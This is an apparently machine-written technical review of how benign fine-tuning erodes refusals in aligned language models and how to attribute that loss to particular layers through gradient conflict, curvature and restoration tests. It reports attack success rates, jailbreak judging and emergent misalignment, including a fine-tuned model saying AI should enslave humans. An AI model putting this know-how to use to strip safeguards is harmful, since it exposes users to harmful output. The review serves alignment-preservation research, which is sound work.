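# Testing which layers cause the loss of alignment in fine-tuned language models

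## Fine-tuning, lost alignment and what makes a layer responsible

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a particular job, such as answering customers, writing code or solving school mathematics, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Most models that developers fine-tune are already aligned, meaning that their makers have trained them to follow instructions, hold to certain values and, most visibly, refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken the effects of that training even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. *Alignment loss* is the decline in aligned behaviour from the *aligned checkpoint* (the model's weights before fine-tuning) to the *fine-tuned checkpoint* (the weights after it).

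Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's dozens of layers. If a few layers account for the loss of alignment, a developer could freeze those during training, or restore their old weights afterwards, and keep most of what the model learned about the new task. Researchers have several ways of identifying these layers, which do not all measure the same thing.

### Layers, gradients and fine-tuning

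Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through its layers in order. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token's vector on its own. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so every later layer can use what earlier layers added. This running sum is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

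The weights are the numbers that fix what each layer computes. Training adjusts them to lower a loss function, which in ordinary fine-tuning measures how improbable the model finds the desired responses. Write $\theta$ for the aligned weights, $x_i$ for a prompt and $y_i$ for the response wanted. Fine-tuning then looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes

$$\sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid x_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

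as small as possible. Nothing in this expression rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. The part of $\Delta\theta$ that falls within one layer is that layer's update. (The expression is the *task loss*. A *safety loss* is the same thing computed on harmful prompts with refusals as the wanted responses. Both are numbers that training can minimise, whereas alignment loss is a change in behaviour.)

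Training computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The optimiser then changes the weights by a small amount in the opposite direction, and the process repeats. Since each weight belongs to one part of the model, a researcher can split the gradient by layer and study each part separately.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a very common alternative that needs less memory and compute. It freezes the original weight matrices. For each matrix it adapts, it trains two much thinner matrices and adds their product to the original. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can take.

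### How much alignment harmless data can cost

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They made five passes through the data in batches of 20, for a total of 25 weight updates. They then measured the model's *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Fine-tuning raised the ASR from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same procedure raised the ASR of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7.3% to 63.6%.

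The Llama figure needs to be read with care because the model lost general competence as well as refusals. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and with 5,000 Alpaca examples it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Restoring a layer in such a model might bring back refusals only because it brings back general competence. The LoRA runs isolate the loss of alignment better. With 100 examples, LoRA left the ASR at 2.4%. With 5,000, the ASR reached 44.8% while MMLU stayed at 65.3%, so the model had stopped refusing almost half of the harmful requests but was still competent.

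The finding goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which showed that ten deliberately harmful examples could remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo. More surprisingly, a single pass through Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst score on a five-point scale, so their rates are not directly comparable with the ASR of Guo and colleagues. They also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate and a much smaller batch than the official recipe that Qi and colleagues followed for Llama, which may explain part of the steeper loss of alignment they saw. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026)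 reports the same problem in models that take audio as input.

How much alignment a model loses can depend heavily on the fine-tuning task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B their own safety training and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three harmless tasks. Its ASR was 66.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics word problems, 46.4% after Python programming, and 6.2% after classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A layer found responsible after one kind of fine-tuning may therefore not be responsible after another.

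### Scoring alignment

ASR is the fraction of a fixed set of harmful requests to which a model gives an unsafe response. Each model produces hundreds of responses, too many to read by hand when comparing many models, so researchers usually use a second language model to judge whether each response is unsafe. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and Alssum and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open model built for this purpose.

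Studies disagree on how far to trust such judges. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama-Guard-3-8B matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five errors were safe responses that it counted as successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges against 6,442 human-labelled samples and found them on average only slightly better than chance in adversarial settings, which inflated ASRs. The audit covered responses to attacks engineered to get past a model's refusals, and responses to plain harmful requests are probably easier to classify, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. But the choice of judge can even change which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals, that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40%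 of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

A judge that errs at the same rate on every model does limited harm to a comparison of layers, because it shifts all the scores together and, if it is better than chance, preserves their order. Errors that vary between models are more harmful because they can change that order. For example, mixing layers from two checkpoints may well produce a model that writes garbled text, which a judge can rate as safe.

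A low ASR also doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Researchers therefore also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. They usually test this with prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Alssum and colleagues tested several defences on a version of the mathematics task with some harmful examples mixed in. Lisa, which adds safety data to the fine-tuning, had the lowest ASR, 1.8%, but its model refused 18.0% of harmless prompts. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises drift from the aligned checkpoint's internal states, had an ASR of 2.7% and refused only 3.0%. Most users would prefer the second model, even though its ASR is slightly higher.

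### Why refusal is only a proxy

Even with over-refusal included, these scores cover only one kind of aligned behaviour. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out that evaluations typically reduce safety to a choice between safe and unsafe, although an answer's helpfulness, its warnings and outright refusal are separate matters. Human and automated judges can also disagree about refusal. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), they agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 97% of cases, but on two of the test sets they disagreed about refusal in 8%.

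Refusal can also return without any repair to the weights. When Guo and colleagues made one of their fine-tuned models begin each response with a fixed apology like "I'm sorry", its ASR fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. At least in that model, ASR evidently depends heavily on the opening words of a response.

The clearest reason for caution is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour far outside it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Yet models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests,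 and models trained to comply with such requests did not show the broad misalignment. The two kinds of alignment loss can therefore occur separately, and a search for the responsible layers that relies on ASR could miss emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions, so averages can also mislead.

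### Four meanings of "this layer is responsible"

Suppose the developer has settled on a score and it has dropped. Someone reports that layer 20 is responsible. That could mean any of the following:

- **Its gradients conflicted.** Within layer 20, the changes that would improve the new task point against the changes that would preserve alignment.
- **It changed most.** The weights of layer 20 moved further than those of other layers, or the internal states that the model computes there drifted furthest from what they were.
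- **Undoing its change repairs the model.** With its aligned weights put back into layer 20, and every other layer left as fine-tuned, the model refuses again. This is a *restoration test*.
- **Its change alone does the damage.** With only the fine-tuned weights of layer 20 inserted into the aligned checkpoint, the model stops refusing. This is an *insertion test*.

Gradient conflict and size of change provide correlational evidence. The researcher observes a fine-tuning run, or inspects the resulting model, and notes what coincided with the loss of alignment. Restoration and insertion are interventions, in which the researcher alters one layer, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

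Every layer in a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so altering a weight in layer 5 changes the internal states at layer 20 even if layer 20's own weights are unchanged. The layer whose internal states change most may therefore not be the layer that caused the change. Similarly, a damp patch on a ceiling grows with the leak and is the most visible change in the house, but replastering it doesn't fix the leaking pipe, which may be two floors up.

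*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) provides both kinds of correlational evidence. It compares an instruction-trained Qwen model with the same model after fine-tuning on insecure code, and with the original base model. The insecure-code model's internal states stayed close to those of the instruction-trained model in the early layers, but drifted towards those of the base model in deeper layers. Small changes to early weights would produce the same pattern if their effects accumulated along the residual stream, so this result doesn't show that the deeper layers are responsible for the loss of alignment.

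Giordani compared the gradients from two sets of training examples with identical insecure code in the answers. In one set, the prompts explained that the code was for teaching. The gradients were often unrelated or opposed, but he computed them for only one set of weights, in the final attention part, so the result cannot rank layers. Neither set consists of alignment training, so this is a looser comparison than one between a task and an alignment objective. Giordani does not claim that the result is definitive causal proof.

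Guo and colleagues give a more direct reason to doubt that conflict is the whole cause, although their experiment concerned training examples and not layers. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled the gradient of openly harmful training data, then fine-tuned Llama on the 100 that resembled it least. If conflict were the whole cause, alignment should have survived. The attack success rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. The gradient score therefore helps predict how much alignment is lost, but most of the loss occurred even with the lowest-scoring examples.

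Different interventions can also lead to different conclusions about which layers are responsible. If the updates to two layers are each enough to stop the refusals, inserting either update into the original model stops them, but restoring either layer's original weights in the fine-tuned model doesn't bring them back, because the other update is still in place. If the refusals stop only when both updates are present, restoring either layer brings them back, but inserting either update alone doesn't stop them. Calling a layer "responsible" is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter says which test was used.

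Despite their weaknesses, correlational scores take much less computation than testing layers directly. Testing each layer of a 32-layer model on the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues collected requires generating and judging 10,560 responses, and testing every pair of layers requires more than 160,000. A gradient calculation over a modest set of examples gives a score for all 32 layers at once, before any fine-tuning.

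## Measuring gradient conflict layer by layer

Gradient conflict occurs when the gradients of the new task and the alignment objective have a negative cosine similarity. Measuring it takes little compute, but relating it to the loss of alignment is harder because cosine similarity compares only the gradients' directions. The damage also depends on how far the weights move and how sensitive the model's refusals are to that movement.

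### Computing the cosine

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint. The aligned checkpoint gives a score before any fine-tuning, and later ones show how the conflict develops.
2. Assemble an *alignment batch*, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, and a *task batch* from the fine-tuning data.
3. Compute the gradient of the safety loss on the alignment batch and of the task loss on the task batch, without changing any weights.
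4. Split both gradients by layer and compute a cosine for each layer.

Write $g^{\text{safe}}_\ell$ and $g^{\text{task}}_\ell$ for the parts of the two gradients that belong to layer $\ell$. The cosine is

$$c_\ell = \frac{g^{\text{safe}}_\ell \cdot g^{\text{task}}_\ell}{\|g^{\text{safe}}_\ell\|\,\|g^{\text{task}}_\ell\|},$$

where the double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are exactly opposed. Training moves the weights against the task gradient, so a small step in a layer with a negative cosine raises the safety loss.

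A single pair of batches gives a noisy reading. It makes sense to repeat the measurement over many pairs, or at many training steps, and then summarise each layer:

- The **conflict rate** is the share of readings in which the cosine is negative.
- The **conflict magnitude** is the average size of the cosine in those readings.
- The **removable energy** is the share of the task gradient's squared norm that disappears if a projection strips out the conflicting part.

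These numbers need a baseline. Two unrelated gradients have a negative cosine about half the time, so a conflict rate of 50% is no evidence of conflict. For the size of the cosine, random directions are a poor baseline, because gradients aren't random and any two batches of text may push on some of the same weights. Random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.00007 for a layer with 200 million weights, so even a cosine of −0.01 would look significant by comparison. A better baseline is the cosine between the task gradient and the gradient from a harmless control batch, such as everyday questions with ordinary answers.

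The measured gradient also depends on where the refusals come from. If the model samples the responses itself and the researcher keeps all of them, the expected gradient is zero for any weights, because raising the probability of one response lowers the probability of others. So at an aligned checkpoint, much of the measured gradient comes from differences between the refusals in the batch and the ones the model would have written, and some of those differences may only be in wording.

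The batch used to compute the alignment gradient can apparently be small. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient from one example with the gradient from a full batch in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main directions of the two overlapped by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score compares sets of directions and ignores sign, so a cosine computed from a single example could still have the wrong sign.

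### Gradient surgery

The measure comes from multi-task learning, in which a single network learns several tasks at once. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, defined two task gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative. Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before the optimiser uses it. For tasks $i$ and $j$ it replaces $g_i$ with

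$$g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j,$$

which is perpendicular to $g_j$. If the cosine is already zero or positive, PCGrad leaves the gradient alone. The part it removes has a squared norm of $c^2\|g_i\|^2$, so the removable energy is simply the square of the cosine. A cosine of −0.1 costs the task 1% of its gradient's energy.

Some methods project out several alignment directions instead of one, and some of the energy this removes is due to chance. Zhang and colleagues show that removing $k$ random directions from a weight matrix with $r$ rows removes, on average, at most $k/r$ of the gradient's energy. For 10 directions and 4,096 rows, that is about 0.24%. Only a share well above this suggests that the task uses the directions that matter for alignment.

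When a network trains on two tasks, the average of two conflicting gradients still lowers the combined loss, so Yu and colleagues did not regard conflict as harmful in itself. They argued that it becomes harmful when it coincides with both a large difference in gradient size and high curvature. The difference in size lets one task dominate the average, and the curvature makes the gain on that task smaller, and the harm to the other larger, than the gradients indicate. Ordinary fine-tuning is a more extreme case because the update contains no alignment gradient to offset the harm when the fine-tuning and alignment gradients conflict.

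*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad's projection. PCGrad works well only if it handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be correct. The order matters only with three or more tasks, so this criticism is weaker when the only objectives are one task and alignment.

### From conflict to a rise in the safety loss

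The case for using conflict to locate harm is a short derivation. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weights of layer $\ell$ by $\Delta_\ell$. If the changes are small, the safety loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx \sum_\ell g^{\text{safe}}_\ell \cdot \Delta_\ell .$$

This is a *first-order* estimate: it treats the loss as a flat slope. Each layer has its own term, so the estimate divides the blame between layers exactly. For one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the layer update is $-\eta\, g^{\text{task}}_\ell$, which gives

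$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta \sum_\ell \|g^{\text{safe}}_\ell\|\,\|g^{\text{task}}_\ell\|\,c_\ell .$$

A negative cosine therefore raises the safety loss, but by an amount that depends on both norms. Consider two layers:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Norm of the alignment gradient | 0.1 | 2 |
| Norm of the task gradient | 0.1 | 1 |
| Removable energy | 25% | 0.25% |
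| First-order rise in the safety loss | 0.005$\eta$ | 0.1$\eta$ |

Layer A has ten times the conflict magnitude and a hundred times the removable energy, but layer B does twenty times as much harm, so ranking by cosine puts them in the wrong order. The conflicting part of the task gradient has the same length, 0.05, in both layers, but the alignment gradient is twenty times larger in layer B, so the safety loss rises twenty times faster along that part. Anyone ranking layers by expected harm should report the product $g^{\text{safe}}_\ell \cdot g^{\text{task}}_\ell$, or at least both norms alongside the cosine.

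### Adam and the length of training

Even the product can be misleading, because developers usually fine-tune with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. These optimisers divide each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones. If layers A and B both took steps of the same length along their task gradients, layer B would do only twice as much harm as layer A.

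Adam can also change the sign of the effect. Take a layer with two weights, a task gradient of (1, −0.1) and an alignment gradient of (0.1, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.05, so there is no conflict, and a plain gradient step lowers the safety loss by 0.05$\eta$. Adam's first step moves each weight by about $\eta$ whatever the size of its gradient, so the layer update is (−$\eta$, $\eta$) and the safety loss rises by 0.4$\eta$. The general formula $\sum_\ell g^{\text{safe}}_\ell \cdot \Delta_\ell$ still works if $\Delta_\ell$ is the step the optimiser actually took, but the cosine between the gradients no longer does.

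A score from the aligned checkpoint also describes only the start of the run. Both gradients change as the weights move, and the task gradient changes with every batch, so a layer that conflicts at the start may stop conflicting ten steps later.

### The curvature objection

A more serious problem is that the first-order estimate may vanish at the points where researchers tend to measure it. At a minimum of the safety loss, the alignment gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined. Close to a minimum, the gradient is small, and noise from the choice of batch can determine its direction. The safety loss still rises as the weights move away from the minimum, but this rise comes from curvature, which a first-order estimate leaves out.

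Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, build a theory on this case. They assume that the aligned checkpoint is already optimal for each aligned behaviour. The loss of that behaviour is then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the whole weight change and $F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change when the weights move in a given direction. In this expression a change and its exact opposite do the same damage. A positive cosine therefore offers no protection, and what counts is how much of the update lies along the sensitive directions, whichever way it points.

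Springer and colleagues describe two ways fine-tuning can move the weights along those sensitive directions. If the task gradient already overlaps with them, the weights drift along them in proportion to training time, and the damage grows with the square of training time. If the task gradient starts out perpendicular to them, the run looks safe, but the curvature of the task loss can still bend the path of training towards them. The drift then grows with the square of training time and the damage with at least the fourth power, so doubling a short run would multiply the damage by at least sixteen, compared with four in the first case. A gradient measurement at the aligned checkpoint can't detect this second kind of drift, because the overlap doesn't exist yet.

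The theory shows that this could happen, but not that it usually does. It describes the early part of training under an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent. It also assumes the bending, which Springer and colleagues did not measure because doing so takes too much compute for models of this size. Real aligned checkpoints don't sit exactly at a minimum either. Near a minimum, the first-order harm is proportional to the size of the weight change and the curvature harm to its square, so the slope may well cause most of the harm in a short run and the curvature most of it in a long one. If the slope along the update is 0.01 and the curvature is 1, the two harms are equal when the weights have moved by 0.02.

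Springer and colleagues tested an *overlap score*, calculated by putting each final weight change into a compressed version of the formula above. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had a second model rate how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. In full fine-tuning, the overlap score generally separated the datasets that caused serious damage from those that caused less. With LoRA, it did not show the same clear relationship.

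The curvature-based overlap score also missed dangerous data that gradient matching had found. An earlier method had used gradient matching to select 100 Alpaca examples as likely to break safety. These raised Llama's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70, whereas 100 random Alpaca examples raised it to only 1.76. Yet the overlap score did not clearly separate the selected examples from the harmless datasets. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning breaks alignment even without the conflicting examples, and they call such conflict a sufficient but not a necessary cause. These results suggest that slope and curvature both matter, and that neither score is safe to use alone.

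### Harm that belongs to no single layer

Curvature causes a further difficulty for anyone who wants to rank layers. Written out by layer, the quadratic formula becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\top} F_{\ell\ell}\,\Delta_\ell \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell \ne m} \Delta_\ell^{\top} F_{\ell m}\,\Delta_m .$$

The first sum gives the damage each layer causes on its own. The second contains products of changes in different layers, and there is no natural way to assign these products to either layer.

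Suppose two layers each have one weight, fine-tuning moves both weights by 1, and each change alone would do damage of 0.5. If the coupling $F_{\ell m}$ is 0.9, the two changes together do damage of 1.9, almost half of which occurs only because both weights moved. If the coupling is −0.9, the two changes nearly cancel and the total damage is 0.1. Restoring the old weight in either layer would then increase the damage to 0.5. A gradient score for each layer, measured at the aligned checkpoint, can't distinguish these two cases. The overlap score can't either, because Springer and colleagues had to compute it separately for each weight matrix.

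Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, derive an exact version of this accounting. They split the change in a loss into a slope term and a curvature term averaged along the line between two checkpoints. For any chosen part of the update, they then split the curvature term into that part's own contribution, the contribution of the rest, and an interaction between the two. They conclude that one part cannot generally be assessed in isolation.

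### Adding up contributions along the training path

Most of these problems come from measuring at a single point. An alternative is to measure the alignment gradient throughout the run and multiply it, at each step, by the movement that really took place. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, developed this method under the name Loss Change Allocation. They applied it to the ordinary training loss, but it works in the same way for the safety loss. The contribution of layer $\ell$ over $T$ steps is

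$$A_\ell = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g^{\text{safe}}_\ell(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1,\ell} - \theta_{t,\ell}),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$. A positive value means that the layer's movement raised the safety loss overall. The method works with any optimiser because it uses the actual steps. It also copes with a start at a minimum, since the alignment gradient becomes nonzero as soon as the weights have moved.

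The contributions of all layers should add up to the total change in the loss, but their sum drifts from it because the loss curves within each step. Lan and colleagues corrected this by replacing the gradient at the start of the step with a weighted average of the gradients at the start, midpoint and end, in the proportions 1:4:1. If the error was still too large, they divided the step further until the cumulative error was below 1%. The extra computation is modest for a short run. Each 25-update run by Guo and colleagues would need about 50 gradient computations on a fixed alignment set.

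The experiments used small image-recognition networks, and knowing which layers raised the training loss in a run didn't reliably predict what would happen if a layer was frozen. In one network, a ResNet, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss over ten runs while every other layer lowered it. Freezing the first layer stopped its harmful contribution, but the other layers then lowered the loss less, and the network ended up no better. Freezing the last layer did improve the result.

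The share of the loss change attributed to each layer also depends on the path that training takes. Suppose a safety loss equals the product of two weights in different layers, and both weights go from 0 to 1, so the loss rises by 1. If the first weight moves before the second, the whole increase is attributed to the second, because the first has no effect on the loss while the second is 0. If the second moves first, the whole increase is attributed to the first, and if they move together, half is attributed to each. Loss Change Allocation correctly divides the loss change along the path that training took, but each layer's share still depends on how the other layers changed.

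### What gradient measurements have found

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on alignment. They computed gradients for refusals, mathematics and code in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and identified each gradient's strongest directions. Ten directions held 85% to 90% of the energy of the refusal gradients, compared with 32% to 48% for mathematics and code. This concentration might be partly due to the repetitive wording of refusals. Equally repetitive harmless answers would be a good control.

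They then tracked the cosine between alignment and task gradients while fine-tuning Llama. For openly harmful data it was strongly negative. For mathematics and code it fluctuated around zero and was negative on most steps, though on some steps the harmless task helped alignment. The sign was similar for both harmless tasks, but after five passes through the data, the ASR had risen from 1.5% to 7.6% for mathematics and to 28.5% for code. The code dataset was several times larger, so the model took many more steps, and small conflicts may have had longer to accumulate.

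This cosine covered the whole model, so it can't show which layers conflict. A whole-model cosine can also hide local conflict, because it is a weighted average of the layer cosines, and positive and negative values can cancel. Ding and colleagues observed such a case outside alignment. They trained Qwen3-4B on several subjects in turn by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 59.9 after training on general question answering. When they instead trained a model on all the subjects together, the whole-model cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout, even though some attention and MLP parts of those gradients consistently conflicted while others agreed.

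Ding and colleagues treat this "only as a hint" that the interference is local, since it describes whole attention or MLP parts at single moments. Their stronger evidence comes from the weight changes after training. They scored each MLP neuron (a single unit within the feed-forward part) by how active it was on both subjects, how much question-answering training had changed it, and whether the changes from the two subjects pointed in opposite directions. Undoing the later changes in the highest-scoring 1.3% of neurons recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics score. The recovery fell to 9.6% when they left direction out of the score and to 9.9% when they left out size. These results fit the derivation above, in which harm depends on direction and size together, although each figure comes from a single training run.

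Giordani compared gradients from insecure code with and without an educational explanation, and these look more like direct opposition. But he subtracted a mean from the gradients before computing their cosines. If he took that mean over both sets together, and the sets were the same size, the subtraction would make the averages of the two sets point in exactly opposite directions, even if the raw gradients were almost identical. Some of the negative cosines may therefore come from the subtraction. None of these three measurements ranks the layers of an aligned model by conflict.

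### Maps of changed internal states

Researchers have layer-by-layer maps of a different quantity, the change in a model's internal states. These often show the largest change near the output, which makes the late layers look responsible for the loss of alignment. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, found that the change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, covering models from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. None of these runs concerned alignment, so a late peak in a model that has lost its refusals may be unrelated to that loss.

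One possible cause of the depth pattern is that later layers receive larger updates because they are closer to the loss. Billa tested this by rescaling every step so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion. When GPT-2 was trained further on text prediction, the upward slope steepened from 0.51 to 0.61 with rescaling. In Pythia-160m, trained in the same way, it fell from 0.13 to zero. Update size thus largely explains the depth pattern in some models but not in others. Even where the slope remains, it doesn't show that the late layers are responsible, because they also inherit the effects of changes in earlier layers.

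Comparing harmful with harmless prompts removes part of this general trend. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The share of harmful requests the model fulfilled rose from 13.3% to 25.3%. They measured how much each layer's internal states changed using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar a layer's states are across a set of prompts before and after training. For each layer, they divided the change on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones.

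The ratio peaked at 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 of 28, and fell below 1 from layer 21 onwards. In the 3B model, which has 36 layers, it peaked in layers 20 to 26 and reached 2.27 at layer 23. Safety-specific change was therefore greatest in the middle or later layers, but not in the last ones, where total change was probably greatest.

Zhu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each layer's internal states. After fine-tuning, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The refusal probe failed at every layer, not just at the peak, so its failure gives little help in locating the cause.

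The peak could also reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts, since harmful requests and everyday instructions differ in more than harmfulness. Computing the same ratio after fine-tuning that leaves safety intact would test this. Zhu and colleagues' 14B Qwen runs and their comparable models from Google and Mistral are candidates, because none of them showed a loss of safety without a loss of reasoning ability. If the same middle layers peaked in those models too, the map would be little help in explaining why the 7B model stopped refusing.

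## Training experiments that reduce conflict or limit which layers learn

A researcher can test a suspected cause by retraining the model without it. If gradient conflict makes the model stop refusing, the model should still refuse after a run that removes the conflicting part of every gradient. If the updates to layers 10 to 15 are the cause, freezing those layers during training should preserve the refusals.

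Such experiments test what would have happened under different training. They don't show where the damage is in an already fine-tuned model, because the rest of the network adapts to the change. Suppose layers 10 and 11 could each learn to make the model comply with harmful requests, and in an ordinary run layer 10 does. Restoring layer 10's aligned weights then brings the refusals back. Freezing layer 10 from the start may not preserve them, because layer 11 can learn the same thing instead. Lan and colleagues saw a similar adjustment in their image network, where freezing a layer that had been raising the loss brought no overall improvement.

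These experiments also need to control for how much the model learns, because anything that slows training tends to protect alignment. A fair comparison requires equal performance on the new task and a control run that removes the same amount of gradient at random, or freezes the same number of randomly chosen weights.

### Projecting out the conflict: SafeGrad

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the PCGrad projection when fine-tuning on data with harmful examples mixed in. At each step, it applies the projection to the whole-model task gradient, adds the alignment gradient to the result and updates the weights with the sum.

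The main experiment used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples that mixed film-review classification with 5% to 25% harmful data. Averaged over five mixtures, the attack success rate was 49.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with SafeGrad, while classification accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. The defence worked about as well on other models, reducing the attack success rate from 53.1% to 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 45.5% to 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

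It is less clear how much of this comes from removing conflict, because SafeGrad also trains the model on safety at every step. The results with 20% harmful data give some idea:

| Training method | ASR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data, no projection | 32.7% |
| SafeGrad, with a safety loss that rewards set refusals | 11.7% |
| SafeGrad, with a safety loss that penalises drift from the aligned model | 4.4% |

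Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the projection, but the rows also differ in the amount of safety training. Mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 others makes one in eleven training examples a safety example. SafeGrad computes a separate alignment gradient at every step and gives it the same weight as the task gradient.

The choice of safety loss had a large effect with the projection in place. With only ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, SafeGrad had an ASR of 31.5% when the loss rewarded set refusals and 4.6% when it penalised drift. The drift penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the aligned checkpoint's. At that checkpoint, the penalty and its gradient are zero. After the weights move by a small $\Delta$, the gradient is approximately $F\Delta$, where $F$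 is the Fisher information matrix. A conflict then means that the next task step would add to the damage already done along sensitive directions. This version of SafeGrad therefore responds to curvature as well as slope, so its success isn't evidence for the simpler theory that conflict at the aligned checkpoint causes the harm.

A short calculation shows why the added alignment gradient might do much of the work. Without the projection, a small step of plain gradient descent along the sum of the two gradients raises the safety loss only if

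$$|c|\,\|g^{\text{task}}\| > \|g^{\text{safe}}\|,$$

where $c$ is their negative cosine. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, the task gradient would have to be more than twenty times as long as the alignment gradient for the conflict to win. That could happen early in a run, when the drift penalty has almost no gradient, but the gradient grows as the model drifts. The ablations vary the number of safety examples, the safety loss and its weight. A run that kept the drift penalty and left out the projection would show what the projection contributes.

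SafeGrad also does not test individual layers. It subtracts a single multiple of the alignment gradient from the task gradient across all layers, which makes the cosine between the two gradients zero over the whole model but not necessarily in each layer. For example, a model might have two layers whose alignment gradients both have length 1, and whose dot products with the task gradient are −3 in the first layer and +2 in the second. The total is −1, so SafeGrad adds half the alignment gradient to the task gradient. The dot products become −2.5 and +2.5, which sum to zero, but the first layer still conflicts almost as much as before.

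SafeGrad also offers little evidence about harmless fine-tuning. Every mixture in the main experiments contained at least 5% harmful data. On data with no harmful examples, the cosine was +0.02, so on average there was no conflict to remove.

### Removing alignment directions: SPF

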